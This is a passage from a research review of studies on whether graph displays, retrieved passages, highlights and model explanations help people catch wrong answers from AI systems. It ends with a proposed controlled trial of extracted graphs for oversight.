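To estimate the contributions, the researchers replace parts of the model with simpler components and fix others, such as the attention pattern, at their values from the original run. These changes make the computation linear, so the researchers can divide the final result among the earlier states, but they also make the graph an approximation of what the model did.

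Guo and colleagues compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each of three datasets whose questions require several facts. In the graphs for correct answers, information passed through longer chains of steps, the nodes had more connections, and no single node dominated. They trained a classifier to predict from the graph whether an answer was correct. On average, its accuracy was 11.5% higher than the model's accuracy in judging its own answers.

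Guo and colleagues call the classifier a detector of unfaithful predictions, but they trained it on labels that recorded only whether the answers were correct. Correctness doesn't show whether a model used the context, since a model can answer correctly from memory or rely heavily on the context and still be wrong. In a further test with 667 questions, they mixed supporting passages with distracting ones. For wrong answers, the graphs contained stronger links from the question to answer words taken from the context, and weaker links within the question. They interpret this as a sign that the model relied on text resembling the question without working out what the question required.

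An intervention supports this interpretation. While the model was answering, the researchers increased attention among the question's words by 50% in the early layers and halved attention to the retrieved text there. In later layers, they strengthened the link between the question and the emerging answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. Since they made all three changes together, the result does not show which ones helped.

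Attribution graphs require access to a model's weights, which companies do not publish for many leading models. Developers who use such a model through an online service have to rerun it with altered passages instead. ContextCite also needs the probability of the original answer. If the service does not provide it, developers can only compare the wording of the answers.

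## How people have used graph displays to check answers

People who check answers with a graph display sometimes catch errors that they could not have seen in the answer alone. They also accept wrong answers because the display looks convincing. Most of the evidence comes from small studies in which researchers watched people work and asked them to think aloud. None of these studies used a graph extracted from the few passages retrieved for a single answer, so their findings may not fully apply to such graphs.

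### Diagrams of the model's own answer

*Graphologue* (Jiang, Dow and colleagues, 2023) describes an interface that draws a node-link diagram while GPT-4 is still writing its answer. GPT-4 marks the entities and relations in its own text, and the software turns each paragraph into a small diagram. On 50 topics, GPT-4 correctly marked 79% of the relations in its answers, and 91% after a round of corrections, so it still left some out.

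Seven experienced ChatGPT users spent 20 minutes with Graphologue, preparing an imaginary lecture. They liked the overview the diagrams gave and went back to the text for details the diagrams lacked. All seven chose topics they already knew well, and nobody asked them to look for errors. Jiang and colleagues suggest that users could verify an answer one relation at a time, but only as a possible future use.

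*KNOWNET* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2024) also compares the answer with outside evidence. The system extracts triples from GPT-4's answers about dietary supplements and Alzheimer's disease, then looks for each one in a graph of about a million relations from biomedical papers. It labels the triple's arrow "support" if that graph contains the same relation, "relevant" if it contains a similar relation or an indirect path, and "unsure" if it contains neither. Users can click the label to see the papers.

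Three of the researchers tried the system on 15 questions, and two outside experts explored it for 15 minutes each. The outside experts valued the links to papers, but the worked examples show that the labels can easily mislead. In one example, GPT-4 wrote that the anaesthetic procaine "may have potential benefits" in slowing Alzheimer's disease. The display included an arrow for the claim that procaine prevents the disease, with the label "support". Under the system's rules, slowing and preventing are only similar, so the label should have been "relevant".

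In another example, GPT-4 stated that the drug rivastigmine treats Parkinson's disease dementia. The graph had no direct link between the two, and Yan and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 might be wrong. But rivastigmine is an approved treatment for this condition, so the graph was incomplete. Elsewhere in the paper, they warn that a relation missing from the graph may still be true. The system also checks only one triple per sentence, so it can miss an important claim.

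### LinkQ: convincing diagrams, wrong answers

Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, deliberately gave people questions that their system tended to get wrong. The system, LinkQ, answers questions from a knowledge graph that already exists:

1. The model asks the user to clarify the question if it is vague.
2. It searches the graph for the entities and relations that the question mentions.
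3. It writes a query in SPARQL, a language for searching such graphs.
4. The user runs the query, and the model summarizes the results.

The results come from the graph, not the model's memory, but the query may retrieve the wrong information. In a test of 120 questions, accuracy ranged from 54% on questions that combine several conditions to 92% on comparisons.

LinkQ has six displays besides the chat window, and the participants used them very differently:

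| Display | What it shows | How participants used it |
|---|---|---|
| State diagram | The step that the system is carrying out | Everyone's clear favourite |
| Query editor | The query, with the model's explanation | Mostly people who knew knowledge graphs |
| Entity-relation table | Names and descriptions of everything in the query | A source of context for experts and non-experts |
| Query graph | The query as nodes and arrows | Studied closely by experts, confusing to others |
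| Results table | The results, with links to their entries in the graph | Everyone's main view of the results |
| Results graph | The same results as linked lists | Nobody's main view |

The participants were 14 practitioners from two organizations, and each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Eight considered themselves experts on knowledge graphs and 11 on language models. Three had helped with LinkQ's early design. They asked questions of Wikidata and of BRON, a cybersecurity graph. Li and colleagues told them that LinkQ would sometimes be wrong, demonstrated an unexpected result, and put caution icons next to the text the model had written.

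Participants still often trusted wrong answers. When LinkQ returned *Gladiator* as the best-picture winner of 2023, one asked, "isn't that movie old?", then reasoned that the recent sequel might explain it. Another query, about security vulnerabilities in Google Chrome, wrongly returned no results. The participant, who worked in cybersecurity, decided that this made sense because Chrome "probably has a lot of support". Both participants knew enough to doubt the answer but used that knowledge to justify it.

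The query graph misled people who understood it. Experts compared it with the query they would have written, and if the two matched, they generally believed the answer. One was certain, before running the query, that the answer would be right. A matching query graph rules out some errors, such as searching for a film's actors instead of its directors. But the query can still name the wrong entity, such as a different film with the same title, and the data may have gaps. One participant wanted to see which other entities called "Poseidon" the model could have chosen.

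Li and colleagues suspect that the state diagram contributed most to over-trust. It highlights each step as the system reaches it, and it looks the same whether the model finds the right entity or the wrong one. Participants said the diagram gave them insight into the process, and some took this as a reason to believe the result. The researchers inferred the diagram's influence from such comments. Nobody used LinkQ without the diagram, so we don't know whether people would have trusted the wrong answers less without it.

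Some participants did check carefully. Seven followed links from the results table to the entries behind them. To check the birthplace of the 2019 Wimbledon champion, for example, they opened the entry for Novak Djokovic, confirmed that he had won that year, and looked for his birthplace. Five cross-checked related facts. When LinkQ named Fergie as the member of the Black Eyed Peas who appeared in the film *Poseidon*, they looked up the band's members, the film's cast and the dates of both.

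Four participants accepted answers without any check. This happened more often with BRON, which most of them had never used. These figures are counts of people, not answers, so they do not give an error detection rate. People using other tools also rarely check on their own initiative. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), beginners made charts with ChatGPT and voiced doubts about its accuracy, but the researchers found only three attempts to verify the data.

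The preference for tables over the results graph is weak evidence against a graph of the passages, because a query usually returns a list, such as films and their directors, and a table suits a list. One participant thought the results graph would be more useful if it included related facts that were not in the query's results. A graph of the passages includes such facts, because it contains everything the extractor found, not just the answer.

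### VArify's first study: planted errors in tables

Lee and colleagues, who built the VArify system for food scientists, first tested a simpler version that displayed the evidence in tables. They chose tables partly because of the preference found in the LinkQ study. Next to the chat window, one table listed the entities that the software had matched with names in the question, and another listed the triples it had retrieved from FoodAtlas.

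Five graduate students used this version, two from food science and three from computer science. They answered questions such as which food is bad for edema, a swelling caused by trapped fluid, and checked the chatbot's answers. The researchers warned them about possible errors and planted some in four ways:

- The software chose at random among the three closest matches for an entity's name, instead of taking the best one.
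- The model's instructions swapped the meanings of positive and negative correlation with a disease.
- The model had to write more subquestions than usual, with no rule against duplicates, so some of the retrieved facts could be redundant or irrelevant.
- The software mixed up which partial answer belonged to which subquestion.

The matched entities, the triples and their relation labels stayed visible in the tables, so a careful reader could have noticed discrepancies.

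The students tended to read the answer first and then search the tables for rows that agreed with it. One stopped after verifying "a couple of strings of information" because the answer "looked right". Another skipped the check when an answer matched expectations, and a third accepted answers that "looked generic enough". Checking this way can make a wrong answer appear supported. For example, an answer might state that a food makes a disease worse when the table shows a negative correlation between a chemical in that food and the disease. A student who searches for the names will find them all, but must also read the relation label to see that the answer reverses the relationship.

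Tables also made the evidence harder to interpret. FoodAtlas connects foods with diseases only through chemicals, so even a simple claim needs two triples:

- (oat bran, contains, linoleic acid)
- (linoleic acid, negatively correlated with, hypercholesterolemia)

The rows that make up a path may be far apart in a long table, and the students had trouble putting such paths together. They also assumed that an entity in many rows was important and that the top rows were the most relevant, but the software had sorted the rows by relation type. Tables thus worked well for LinkQ's lists of results but badly for VArify's paths.

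The study cannot show what share of the planted errors the students caught. The errors were planted partly at random and the model wrote its answers live, so the number of visible errors varied between tasks.

### VArify's second study: evidence before the answer

Lee and colleagues then replaced the tables with a graph and delayed the answer. VArify first shows the graph and a short summary of the retrieved facts, and the answer appears only after the user ticks a box to confirm having reviewed them. This delay is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people stop and think before they accept a recommendation. Researchers have tested other such designs in experiments with control groups.

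The graph puts diseases, chemicals and foods in separate columns, so a path from a food to a disease runs across the screen. If a relation came from a paper, users can open the sentence it was taken from. They can also correct an entity match, or delete a subquestion or an entity, and then run the question again.

Five graduate students and one senior researcher, all with at least three years of experience in food science, each used the system for about an hour. They assessed claims about spinach and gout, honey and diabetes, and foods relevant to heart disease. This time the researchers planted no errors, so any mistakes came from the model (GPT-4o), the retrieval steps or FoodAtlas.

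One participant noticed that very few foods were connected to heart disease. The list of matches showed that the software had matched "heart disease" with "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition in which a lung disorder strains the heart. The participant chose "heart diseases" instead, ran the question again, and found that the new context made "so much more sense now". The mistake was visible in the sparse graph but would not have been in the answer's wording, and only someone who expected more foods would have noticed it.

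The same participant questioned a relation stating that blueberries contain curcumin, the yellow pigment in turmeric. The source sentence described an experiment in which researchers injected curcumin into blueberries. The extraction step had apparently recorded an experimental treatment as a natural component. This is the clearest case in these studies of a provenance link exposing an extraction error. But the participant opened the link because the claim was improbable. A user would have had little reason to check if the graph had wrongly listed a compound that many fruits contain.

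Another participant saw that honey appeared in the answer but not in the graph, and concluded that the model had drawn on parametric knowledge. This is plausible because VArify sends some subquestions to a model that receives no graph facts. But as Lee and colleagues point out, the comparison did not show where the statement came from or whether it was correct. A third participant thought the graph was more specific than the answers but might be incomplete. So participants did not automatically reject a statement because it was missing from the graph.

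Two participants also noticed that the graph had no information about dosage, intake or concentration. Without it, nobody can tell whether the amount of a chemical in a normal portion of food has any effect. Plain triples tend to lose qualifiers like these, and the participants noticed they were absent because they knew what a nutrition study should report.

Participants had mixed reactions to the delayed answer. One looked for answers in the graph before ticking the box. Another found the delay confusing because the summary felt "not directly related to the prompt task", and two sometimes overlooked the box. Lee and colleagues also warn that the summary can omit or distort evidence because a model writes it, and that users who trust it may look less closely at the graph. The first text they read would then shape their judgment, as the answer did in the earlier study.

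The paper also contains an invented scenario about a researcher called Alice. She finds that the graph lists ozone as a component of pineapple because a source mentions pineapple "treated with ozone". She then corrects the match for heart disease, deletes three unhelpful subquestions and gets a better answer. The scenario shows what the software can do, but it is not evidence that real users would check answers this thoroughly.

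### Facts that nobody on either side of the screen has

Lee and colleagues classify information by whether the system retrieved it and whether the user already knows it. If a fact is neither retrieved nor known, the user sees no sign that it exists. The user can then check every relation shown, find no fault, and still accept an answer that the missing fact would overturn.

A fact that the system retrieved can also be missing from a graph of the passages because the extractor skipped it. The table below adds this case to their scheme.

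| Where the fact is | If the user knows it | If the user does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| In the graph | The user can compare it with the answer | The user can learn it and open its source |
| In the passages but not in the graph | The user may miss it and look for it in the passages | Only reading the passages will reveal it |
| Not retrieved | The user may miss it and search again | Nothing on the screen points to it |

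The exception in the invented trial of drug A belongs in the middle row. A doctor who knows that drug B can interfere with drug A would look for a link between them, find none, and read the passage, but to a patient the graph would seem complete. The people who most need a checking aid often know the least about the subject, so they are the least likely to notice what the aid lacks. Consistent with this, participants in the LinkQ study accepted more answers unchecked when they were less familiar with the graph.

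### Tools for developers and office workers

*XGraphRAG* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a graph of the passages in one respect, because a language model extracted its graph from text. It was designed for developers who want to know why a GraphRAG system gave a wrong answer. *FootprintRAG* (2026) notes that tools for inspecting RAG often take the developer's perspective.

In their worked example, a question about news articles asks who had focused on misinformation about the Israel-Hamas conflict and was enforcing several digital laws. The system answered Meta instead of the European Commission. The tool traced the mistake to two omissions. One passage connects the Commission with the conflict, but the model did not extract this relation, apparently because the text kept changing its subject and using pronouns. The model also failed to extract the Commission's role in enforcing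 two of the laws, which another passage explicitly mentions.

Because the developer had entered the correct answer and the supporting text beforehand, the software could highlight where each missing fact had dropped out. A person checking an answer does not have the correct one to compare it with.

Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment with 14 RAG engineers and experts. Each used two interfaces in random order: XGraphRAG and Kotaemon, a popular interface that also draws a graph and links it to the source text. On six diagnostic tasks, the participants were faster and more accurate with XGraphRAG. However, the instructions told them what had gone wrong. For example, one task stated that an answer was wrong because the system had failed to retrieve the entity "Google", and asked them to find the missing information. Kotaemon also lacked some of the functions that the tasks required. The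 experiment shows that a suitable display helps people find the cause of a known error, which is easier than noticing an error.

*VizCopilot* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), from a team with the same lead researcher as VArify, added a map of a company's files to a chatbot for office workers. The map is a treemap, a rectangle divided into topics, with a dot for each email, document or message. It shows no relations, but it highlights the items that the chatbot retrieved and leaves the rest visible. If a user asks for a summary of everything related to marketing and the marketing area stays unhighlighted, the user can see that something is missing, which a graph of only the retrieved passages could not show.

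Fourteen people tried a chat-only version first and then VizCopilot, using made-up records of a company of about 1,000 employees. One task was to identify an employee who had the same name as several others. The chatbot described them all as one person, and ten of the 14 participants noticed this when they looked at the individual files. An extracted graph that merged the employees would contain the same mistake, and users could find it only by checking the separate sources.

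Lee and colleagues give no matching figure for the chat-only version, so it is unclear how much the map helped. Everyone used the chat-only version first, so practice may also have helped them when they later used the map. Without the map, participants tried to test the chatbot by repeating or rephrasing their questions, mostly to little effect.

Participants still decided when to check answers. They were less likely to check when a prompt "felt" simple, and they often misjudged which prompts were simple. Some distrusted the model's summaries of each topic and wanted to go straight to the right file. Many felt that seeing the retrieved files increased their trust in the chatbot. Lee and colleagues consider this a benefit, but they did not measure whether trust rose more for right answers than for wrong ones. LinkQ's displays also increased trust, including in wrong answers.

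### Why some errors came to light

Part of the contrast between LinkQ and VArify comes from the study designs. The LinkQ team knew in advance which questions tended to produce wrong answers, so they could see people accept them. In VArify's second study, nobody planted errors or listed the ones that occurred, so the researchers could report the errors that participants found but not count the ones that participants missed. The six food scientists may have caught most of the errors on their screens or only a few.

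The displays also differed in what they gave people to check against. In the successful checks, people reached something that could contradict the answer or the graph, such as the sentence about injected curcumin, the list of alternative disease names or the separate employee files. LinkQ's state diagram and query graph could not do this, because they only described the process that had produced the answer. LinkQ also linked to individual entries, which could contradict the answer, and half the participants followed those links. The person who wondered about *Gladiator* could have found the date of its award by opening the film's entry.

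In the two studies, subject knowledge made one person investigate the blueberries and another doubt *Gladiator*, but only the first went on to check. VArify's design may have encouraged the checking, since it presents the evidence as something to inspect and repair. The two people may also have had different habits. The studies had few participants, and neither had a group that used a different display for the same questions, so they cannot separate these explanations.

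The errors people caught were also fairly conspicuous. They included an improbable ingredient, a food missing from the graph, a suspiciously short list and an employee with several jobs. None of the studies describes a participant who noticed that a relation had lost an exception stated in its source, as happens with drug B in the invented trial. The food scientists who noticed that dosage was missing came closest, but it was missing from the whole graph, and a single missing condition is harder to notice when the rest of the graph looks complete.

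The next table compares the studies on the features that matter most for interpreting them.

| Study | What the display showed | Participants | Did the researchers know of specific errors? | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphologue | The model's answer | 7 | No | None |
| KNOWNET | The answer, matched with a graph from the literature | 2 outside experts | No | GPT-4's answers, in a demonstration |
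| LinkQ | A query to an existing graph, and its results | 14 | Yes | None |
| VArify, first study | Facts from an existing graph, in tables | 5 | Partly, since planting was random | None |
| VArify, second study | Facts from an existing graph, as a graph | 6 | No | None |
| XGraphRAG | A graph extracted from news articles | 14 | Yes, and they told the participants | Another graph display |
| VizCopilot | A map of files | 14 | Yes, the confusion of names | Chat only, always first |

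The small samples leave wide margins of error. If VizCopilot's 14 participants had been a random sample of users, 10 out of 14 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 88%. Likewise, none of LinkQ's 14 participants preferred the results graph, but as many as one user in five could still prefer it. The samples were not random, though. Most participants were researchers, engineers or graduate students, who may check more carefully than the public, and the researchers were watching them.

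A graph of the passages would also be much smaller than Wikidata or FoodAtlas, and its user could read all the source text in a few minutes, which could make checking easier. But nobody would have reviewed the graph before the user saw it, which could make checking harder. None of the studies compared people given such a graph with people given only the passages, so they do not show whether the graph would help people catch more errors than reading alone.

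## Controlled experiments on other aids for checking answers

Two searches of research preprints posted since 2025 found no controlled experiment that compared people who had an extracted graph with people who had only the passages. Such a study may still exist, since the searches did not cover medical databases or the wider web. Of the closest matches, the XGraphRAG experiment by Wang and colleagues had no passages-only condition, and the VizCopilot study by Lee and colleagues had no graph.

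Researchers have run controlled experiments on other aids, such as retrieved passages, explanations, highlights and lists of matched claims. In most of these experiments, people had to decide whether to accept an answer with the help of something the software displayed beside it, much as the user of a graph does. In several, the researchers knew which answers were wrong, so they could measure the error detection rate, the share of wrong answers that people reject. These experiments are the closest evidence available, but none tested an extracted graph, so applying their results to graphs requires further argument.

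### Full text, passages or a model's explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian science agency CSIRO, recruited 162 US adults online to check facts taken from three articles about threatened animals. A small open model, GPT-OSS 20B, had filled in five fields for each article, such as the location of the study, the threats to the animal and the main finding. All 15 of its answers were correct, so the researchers had the model write a plausible wrong version of each. For a study of the capercaillie, a large grouse, the wrong version gave the location as Alberta, Canada, instead of Scotland. The researchers showed participants a mix of answers, about 30% of them wrong.

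The researchers randomly assigned 54 people to each of three aids. One group had the full article with a search function. Another had only the three paragraphs that best matched the answer by keyword. The third had only GPT-OSS 20B's explanation of the answer.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy of judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
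| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Error detection rate (derived) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Correct answers accepted (derived) | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |

The times are for correct judgments only. The explanation nearly halved the time, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. However, only 70% of the answers were correct, and people with explanations accepted far more than that, so a developer should be cautious about choosing explanations based on the first two rows alone.

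Irons and colleagues give the accuracy on wrong answers only in a chart, but the averages imply approximate values. Let *d* be the error detection rate and *c* the share of correct answers that people accept. Then

accuracy = 0.7c + 0.3d

acceptance = 0.7c + 0.3(1 − d)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes *c*:

accuracy − acceptance = 0.6d − 0.3

d = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6

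For the group with explanations, this gives (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6 ≈ 0.40. The same formula gives 0.74 for the full article and 0.81 for the passages. These derived figures assume that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong in every group. If the true share had been 27% or 33%, none of the three rates would change by more than four percentage points. The researchers' own tests also show that people with explanations caught significantly fewer errors than people with either of the other aids.

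The passages look better than the full article on this measure, but people given passages also rejected more of the correct answers, about 16% compared with 9% among people given the full article. The average of the two derived rates is 82% in both groups. The passages seem to have made people more likely to reject answers in general, without making them better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected an answer when the three paragraphs did not contain enough to confirm it.

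Overall accuracy also depends heavily on how common errors are. If 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the derived rates imply an accuracy of 95% with explanations, 90% with the full article and 84% with passages. But someone who accepted every answer without checking would also be right 95% of the time. People can therefore have high overall accuracy with an aid that does almost nothing to help them catch errors.

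### Why the explanations misled people

The prompt told the model to justify the answer, whether it was right or wrong. But participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so they had reason to expect an impartial check. For some wrong answers, the model ignored the prompt and explained why the answer was incorrect, and the researchers kept these explanations. So people probably caught even fewer than 40% of the errors that the model defended. Irons and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation that gives the case for and against an answer might do less harm.

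People did not notice that they were missing more errors. All three groups rated their confidence at 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 and trusted the aids about equally. But the explanations' persuasiveness raised trust in the AI that had produced the answers. The group with explanations rated their trust in it at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the group with the full article and 4.3 for the group with passages.

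For single facts, such as a location, accuracy did not differ significantly between the aids. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, though that difference may be due to chance. Three paragraphs may not contain every part of an article that a summary draws on.

Two features of the study limit its usefulness to designers. The participants were members of the public with no stake in the data, and professionals might examine an explanation more critically. The researchers also excluded responses from people who had hardly opened the aid, so the results describe people who did look at it, which many users of a real product would not do.

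### Highlights that link an answer to its facts

An aid can make users more likely to accept an answer even when it does not argue for that answer. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models mark the key facts in a question and then mark the same facts in their reasoning. The interface showed matching facts in the same colour, so a user could trace a number in the reasoning back to the question.

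The researchers asked 63 students to judge ten responses each to arithmetic and reading questions, with a limit of two minutes per response. Half of the responses in the pool were wrong. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same responses without them.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 62.4 s | 47.3 s |
| Correct responses accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
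| Wrong responses rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |

People varied a great deal. If the two groups were about equal in size, the spread that Nguyen and colleagues report implies a margin of error of about 12 points for the six-point gain on correct responses and about 13 points for the 17-point loss on wrong ones, so the harm is better established than the benefit.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights should still improve accuracy in practice because models are usually right. Based on their averages, highlights would improve accuracy if fewer than about 25% of the responses were wrong. But this is a weak argument for a checking aid, since people check responses to find the wrong ones.

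The highlights probably misled people because they mark which facts the reasoning uses, and wrong reasoning can use all the right facts. A model that adds two prices when it should subtract them still uses both numbers from the question. Provenance links in a graph have the same weakness, as in the earlier example of Bob's birthplace, where every relation was correct but the answer did not follow from them.

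### Explanations and sources together

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources separately and together. Each of their 308 participants answered eight factual yes-or-no questions with the help of responses from an imaginary AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The explanations came from ChatGPT, and the sources were three web links per response from the search service Perplexity.

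| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 67.2% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 31.8% | 73.4% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 79.9% |

The rejection rates are low because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed. The differences between the rows are more informative. An explanation made people more likely to accept any answer. Sources made them more likely to accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the improvement in rejecting wrong answers.

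Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. People rejected 37.0% of the wrong answers when they opened a link, compared with 24.2% when links were available but they opened none. They also took about twice as long when they opened one. This comparison is weaker than the one in the table because people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with. People who opened a source still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the sources were relevant and mostly accurate.

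Some participants reacted to the links without reading them. Several wrote that an answer with sources seemed more credible, and 29 said they had disagreed with Theta because it gave no sources. A designer who adds provenance links to a graph should expect some people to use them to check the answer and others to believe the answer because the links are there.

Visible contradictions in explanations also helped people reject wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People rejected 30.3% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations and 16.7% of those with consistent ones. The researchers did not plant these contradictions, so some of the difference may come from the three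 questions.

### Supplying a missing fact

An older experiment addresses omissions more directly. Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023), in *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, used questions that require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. In one example, the user asks which non-Swedish actress starred in *The Light Between Oceans*, and the system answers Alicia Vikander. The paragraph about the film confirms that she was in it, but the answer is wrong because she is Swedish, which the user could learn only from a second paragraph.

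The researchers showed 95 people ten answers each, three of which were wrong. When people saw only one paragraph, they accepted 61% of the wrong answers, although they often lacked the information needed to judge them. When they also saw the second paragraph, which contained the missing fact, they accepted 47%. They accepted correct answers at nearly the same rate, 89% and 88%, so the missing fact made them better at telling right from wrong and not just more suspicious.

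The extra paragraph also made people more confident, including when they were wrong. Highlighting the important sentences in both paragraphs did not further reduce over-reliance. Goyal and colleagues knew in advance which paragraph was missing and which sentences mattered, so software that has to find them would probably help less.

This result supports using a graph that connects facts from separate passages. It also suggests that if the extraction omits one of those facts, users may still accept the answer, as many people do when they see only part of the evidence.

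### Trust, preference and understanding

Some studies of checking aids did not measure error detection, and their results are easy to overstate. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested the aid most like an extracted graph. Their system uses a language model to split research papers and answers into claims, then matches the two sets. It lists the papers' relevant claims in teal if the answer includes them and in red if it omits them, each with supporting evidence from the paper. Like a graph, it shows statements extracted by a model, which may miss or distort some of them, but it does not draw entities or relations. In tests on two collections, the system extracted 62% and 88% of the reference claims.

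Twenty-six NASA researchers edited two drafts that a model had written about papers on Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one draft and an ordinary interface that linked sentences to the original text for the other.

| | Linked source text | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the final text to the draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

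The drops in trust and usability were statistically significant. The similarity score, which Martin-Boyle and colleagues used to measure reliance, did not differ significantly. They conclude that PaperTrail made people more cautious but did not change their behavior.

The score is a poor guide to whether people caught errors because it counts the words a person added, deleted or replaced. Inserting "not" into a false sentence can correct a serious mistake and barely change the score, while rewriting a true paragraph for style changes it a lot. The researchers planted no errors, so they also could not tell whether the lower trust was justified. Participants had only about 20 minutes per task, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer each new question. One participant reported depending on the AI more because time was short.

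Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, found that aids can change which of two responses people trust. They showed 21 online workers a better and a worse response to the same question and asked which they trusted more, then asked again after adding an explanation. They tested three kinds:

- *Source attribution* listed the passages behind a response, or stated that it had no traceable origin.
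- *Factual grounding* linked each statement to a passage, or warned that nobody could check the claims against sources.
- *Information coverage* stated whether a response covered several aspects of the topic, and named the aspects it might have missed.

People chose the better response in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and 165 with them. In 69 cases they switched from the worse response to the better one: 27 with factual grounding, 23 with source attribution and 19 with information coverage. The last three counts come from different questions, so they do not show which kind of explanation works best.

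The experiment used only truthful explanations, and those attached to the worse responses described the responses' faults. It shows that people often respond to an accurate warning, but even with one they failed to choose the better response in 45% of comparisons. An extracted graph that omits a fact comes with no such warning. The sample was also narrow, since six of the 21 workers supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. Everyone first judged the responses without explanations, so some people may have changed their minds simply because the researchers asked again.

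A display can also improve understanding without improving judgment. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared plain text with two visualizations of the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. One visualization showed the stages of reasoning as expandable blocks, and the other showed them as a timeline. A second model grouped and summarized the steps. Each of the 18 participants examined three problems, one in each format.

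Participants wrote better summaries of the model's strategy with either visualization (median score 1.5 out of 2) than with plain text (median 1). They also found the blocks less demanding than the text. But about as many judged the final answer correctly in each condition (17 of 18 with the text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline). The problems were easy enough for people to solve themselves, so there was almost no room for improvement. The study doesn't show whether the visualizations would help with answers that are harder to check.

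Felder and colleagues had also tried a node-link diagram in a pilot with four experts. One liked its arrows, but the others preferred the two displays that were used in the main study. In long pieces of reasoning, lines crossed and readers had to search for the next node, so the diagram was no easier to follow than a display with a fixed reading order. This is only weak evidence against graphs of retrieved passages, because reasoning is a sequence with few branches, while facts about several entities often form a network.

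### Would a graph work like passages or like an explanation?

Like retrieved passages, an extracted graph gathers evidence without judging the answer. Irons and colleagues cite earlier research on automation, which found that software that gathers information usually helps people, while software that recommends a decision makes them less likely to notice its errors. The extractor can build a graph from the passages without being given the answer, so the graph need not support the answer and can even contradict it.

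A graph also resembles a model's explanation. A model writes it, its wording can differ from the source, and it looks orderly whether or not it is complete. Li and colleagues saw people over-trust LinkQ's displays although these gave no verdict on the answer. The two likenesses lead to different predictions:

| | If a graph works like retrieved passages | If a graph works like a model's explanation |
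|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | People catch about as many as with the full text | People miss many more |
| Correct answers | People reject more of them, especially if the graph lacks a fact that the answer needs | People accept nearly all of them |
| Lists and summaries | Some answers look unsupported because part of the evidence is missing | Over-reliance increases most here |
| Trust in the answering model | Little change | An increase |
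| Time | Less than with the full text | Less still |

The prediction about time may not hold if users look at the graph and then read the passages as well, because the graph could then take more time than it saves. In the CSIRO experiment, by contrast, the passages and explanations replaced the article.

Which set of predictions holds probably depends on the type of error. Most of the wrong answers in the CSIRO experiment named the wrong thing, such as Alberta instead of Scotland or drones instead of camera traps. A graph of the article would probably include Scotland but not Alberta, so it would expose the error much as a passage would. In the invented trial of drug A, the graph omits the same exception as the answer, so it supports the wrong answer, as an explanation written to defend it would. The derived 81% detection rate for passages doesn't show how often people would catch this kind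 of error with a graph, because a passage would still contain the exception.

How much a graph works like an explanation also depends on whether people open its provenance links. Those who look only at the diagram see a model's account of the retrieved passage rather than the passage itself. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a source, so for many users a graph may work more like an explanation than its designers intend. Colouring the nodes green or red, as some of the automatic detectors do, would make the graph even more like an explanation, because it would then show users a recommended decision.

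## How to test whether a graph improves oversight

A controlled trial could show whether an extracted graph works more like a retrieved passage or more like a model's explanation. Researchers would first establish which AI answers were supported, then show the supported and unsupported answers to people, vary what appeared next to each one, and record which ones people accepted. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, separates two conditions for noticing a problem: the cues must be accessible to the overseer, and the overseer must detect them. A graph can fail the first condition by omitting the exception about drug B, or the second by showing it where the overseer doesn't look.

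### Five displays

Researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of five displays for the whole session.

| Display next to the answer | Why the trial needs it |
|---|---|
| Passages alone | It is the baseline |
| Passages with citations | Ordinary links from the answer to the passages may work as well as a graph |
| Passages with the extracted graph | This is the aid under test |
| Extracted graph alone | Many users will look at the diagram and never read the text |
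| Passages with an uninformative graph | A diagram may affect people whatever it contains |

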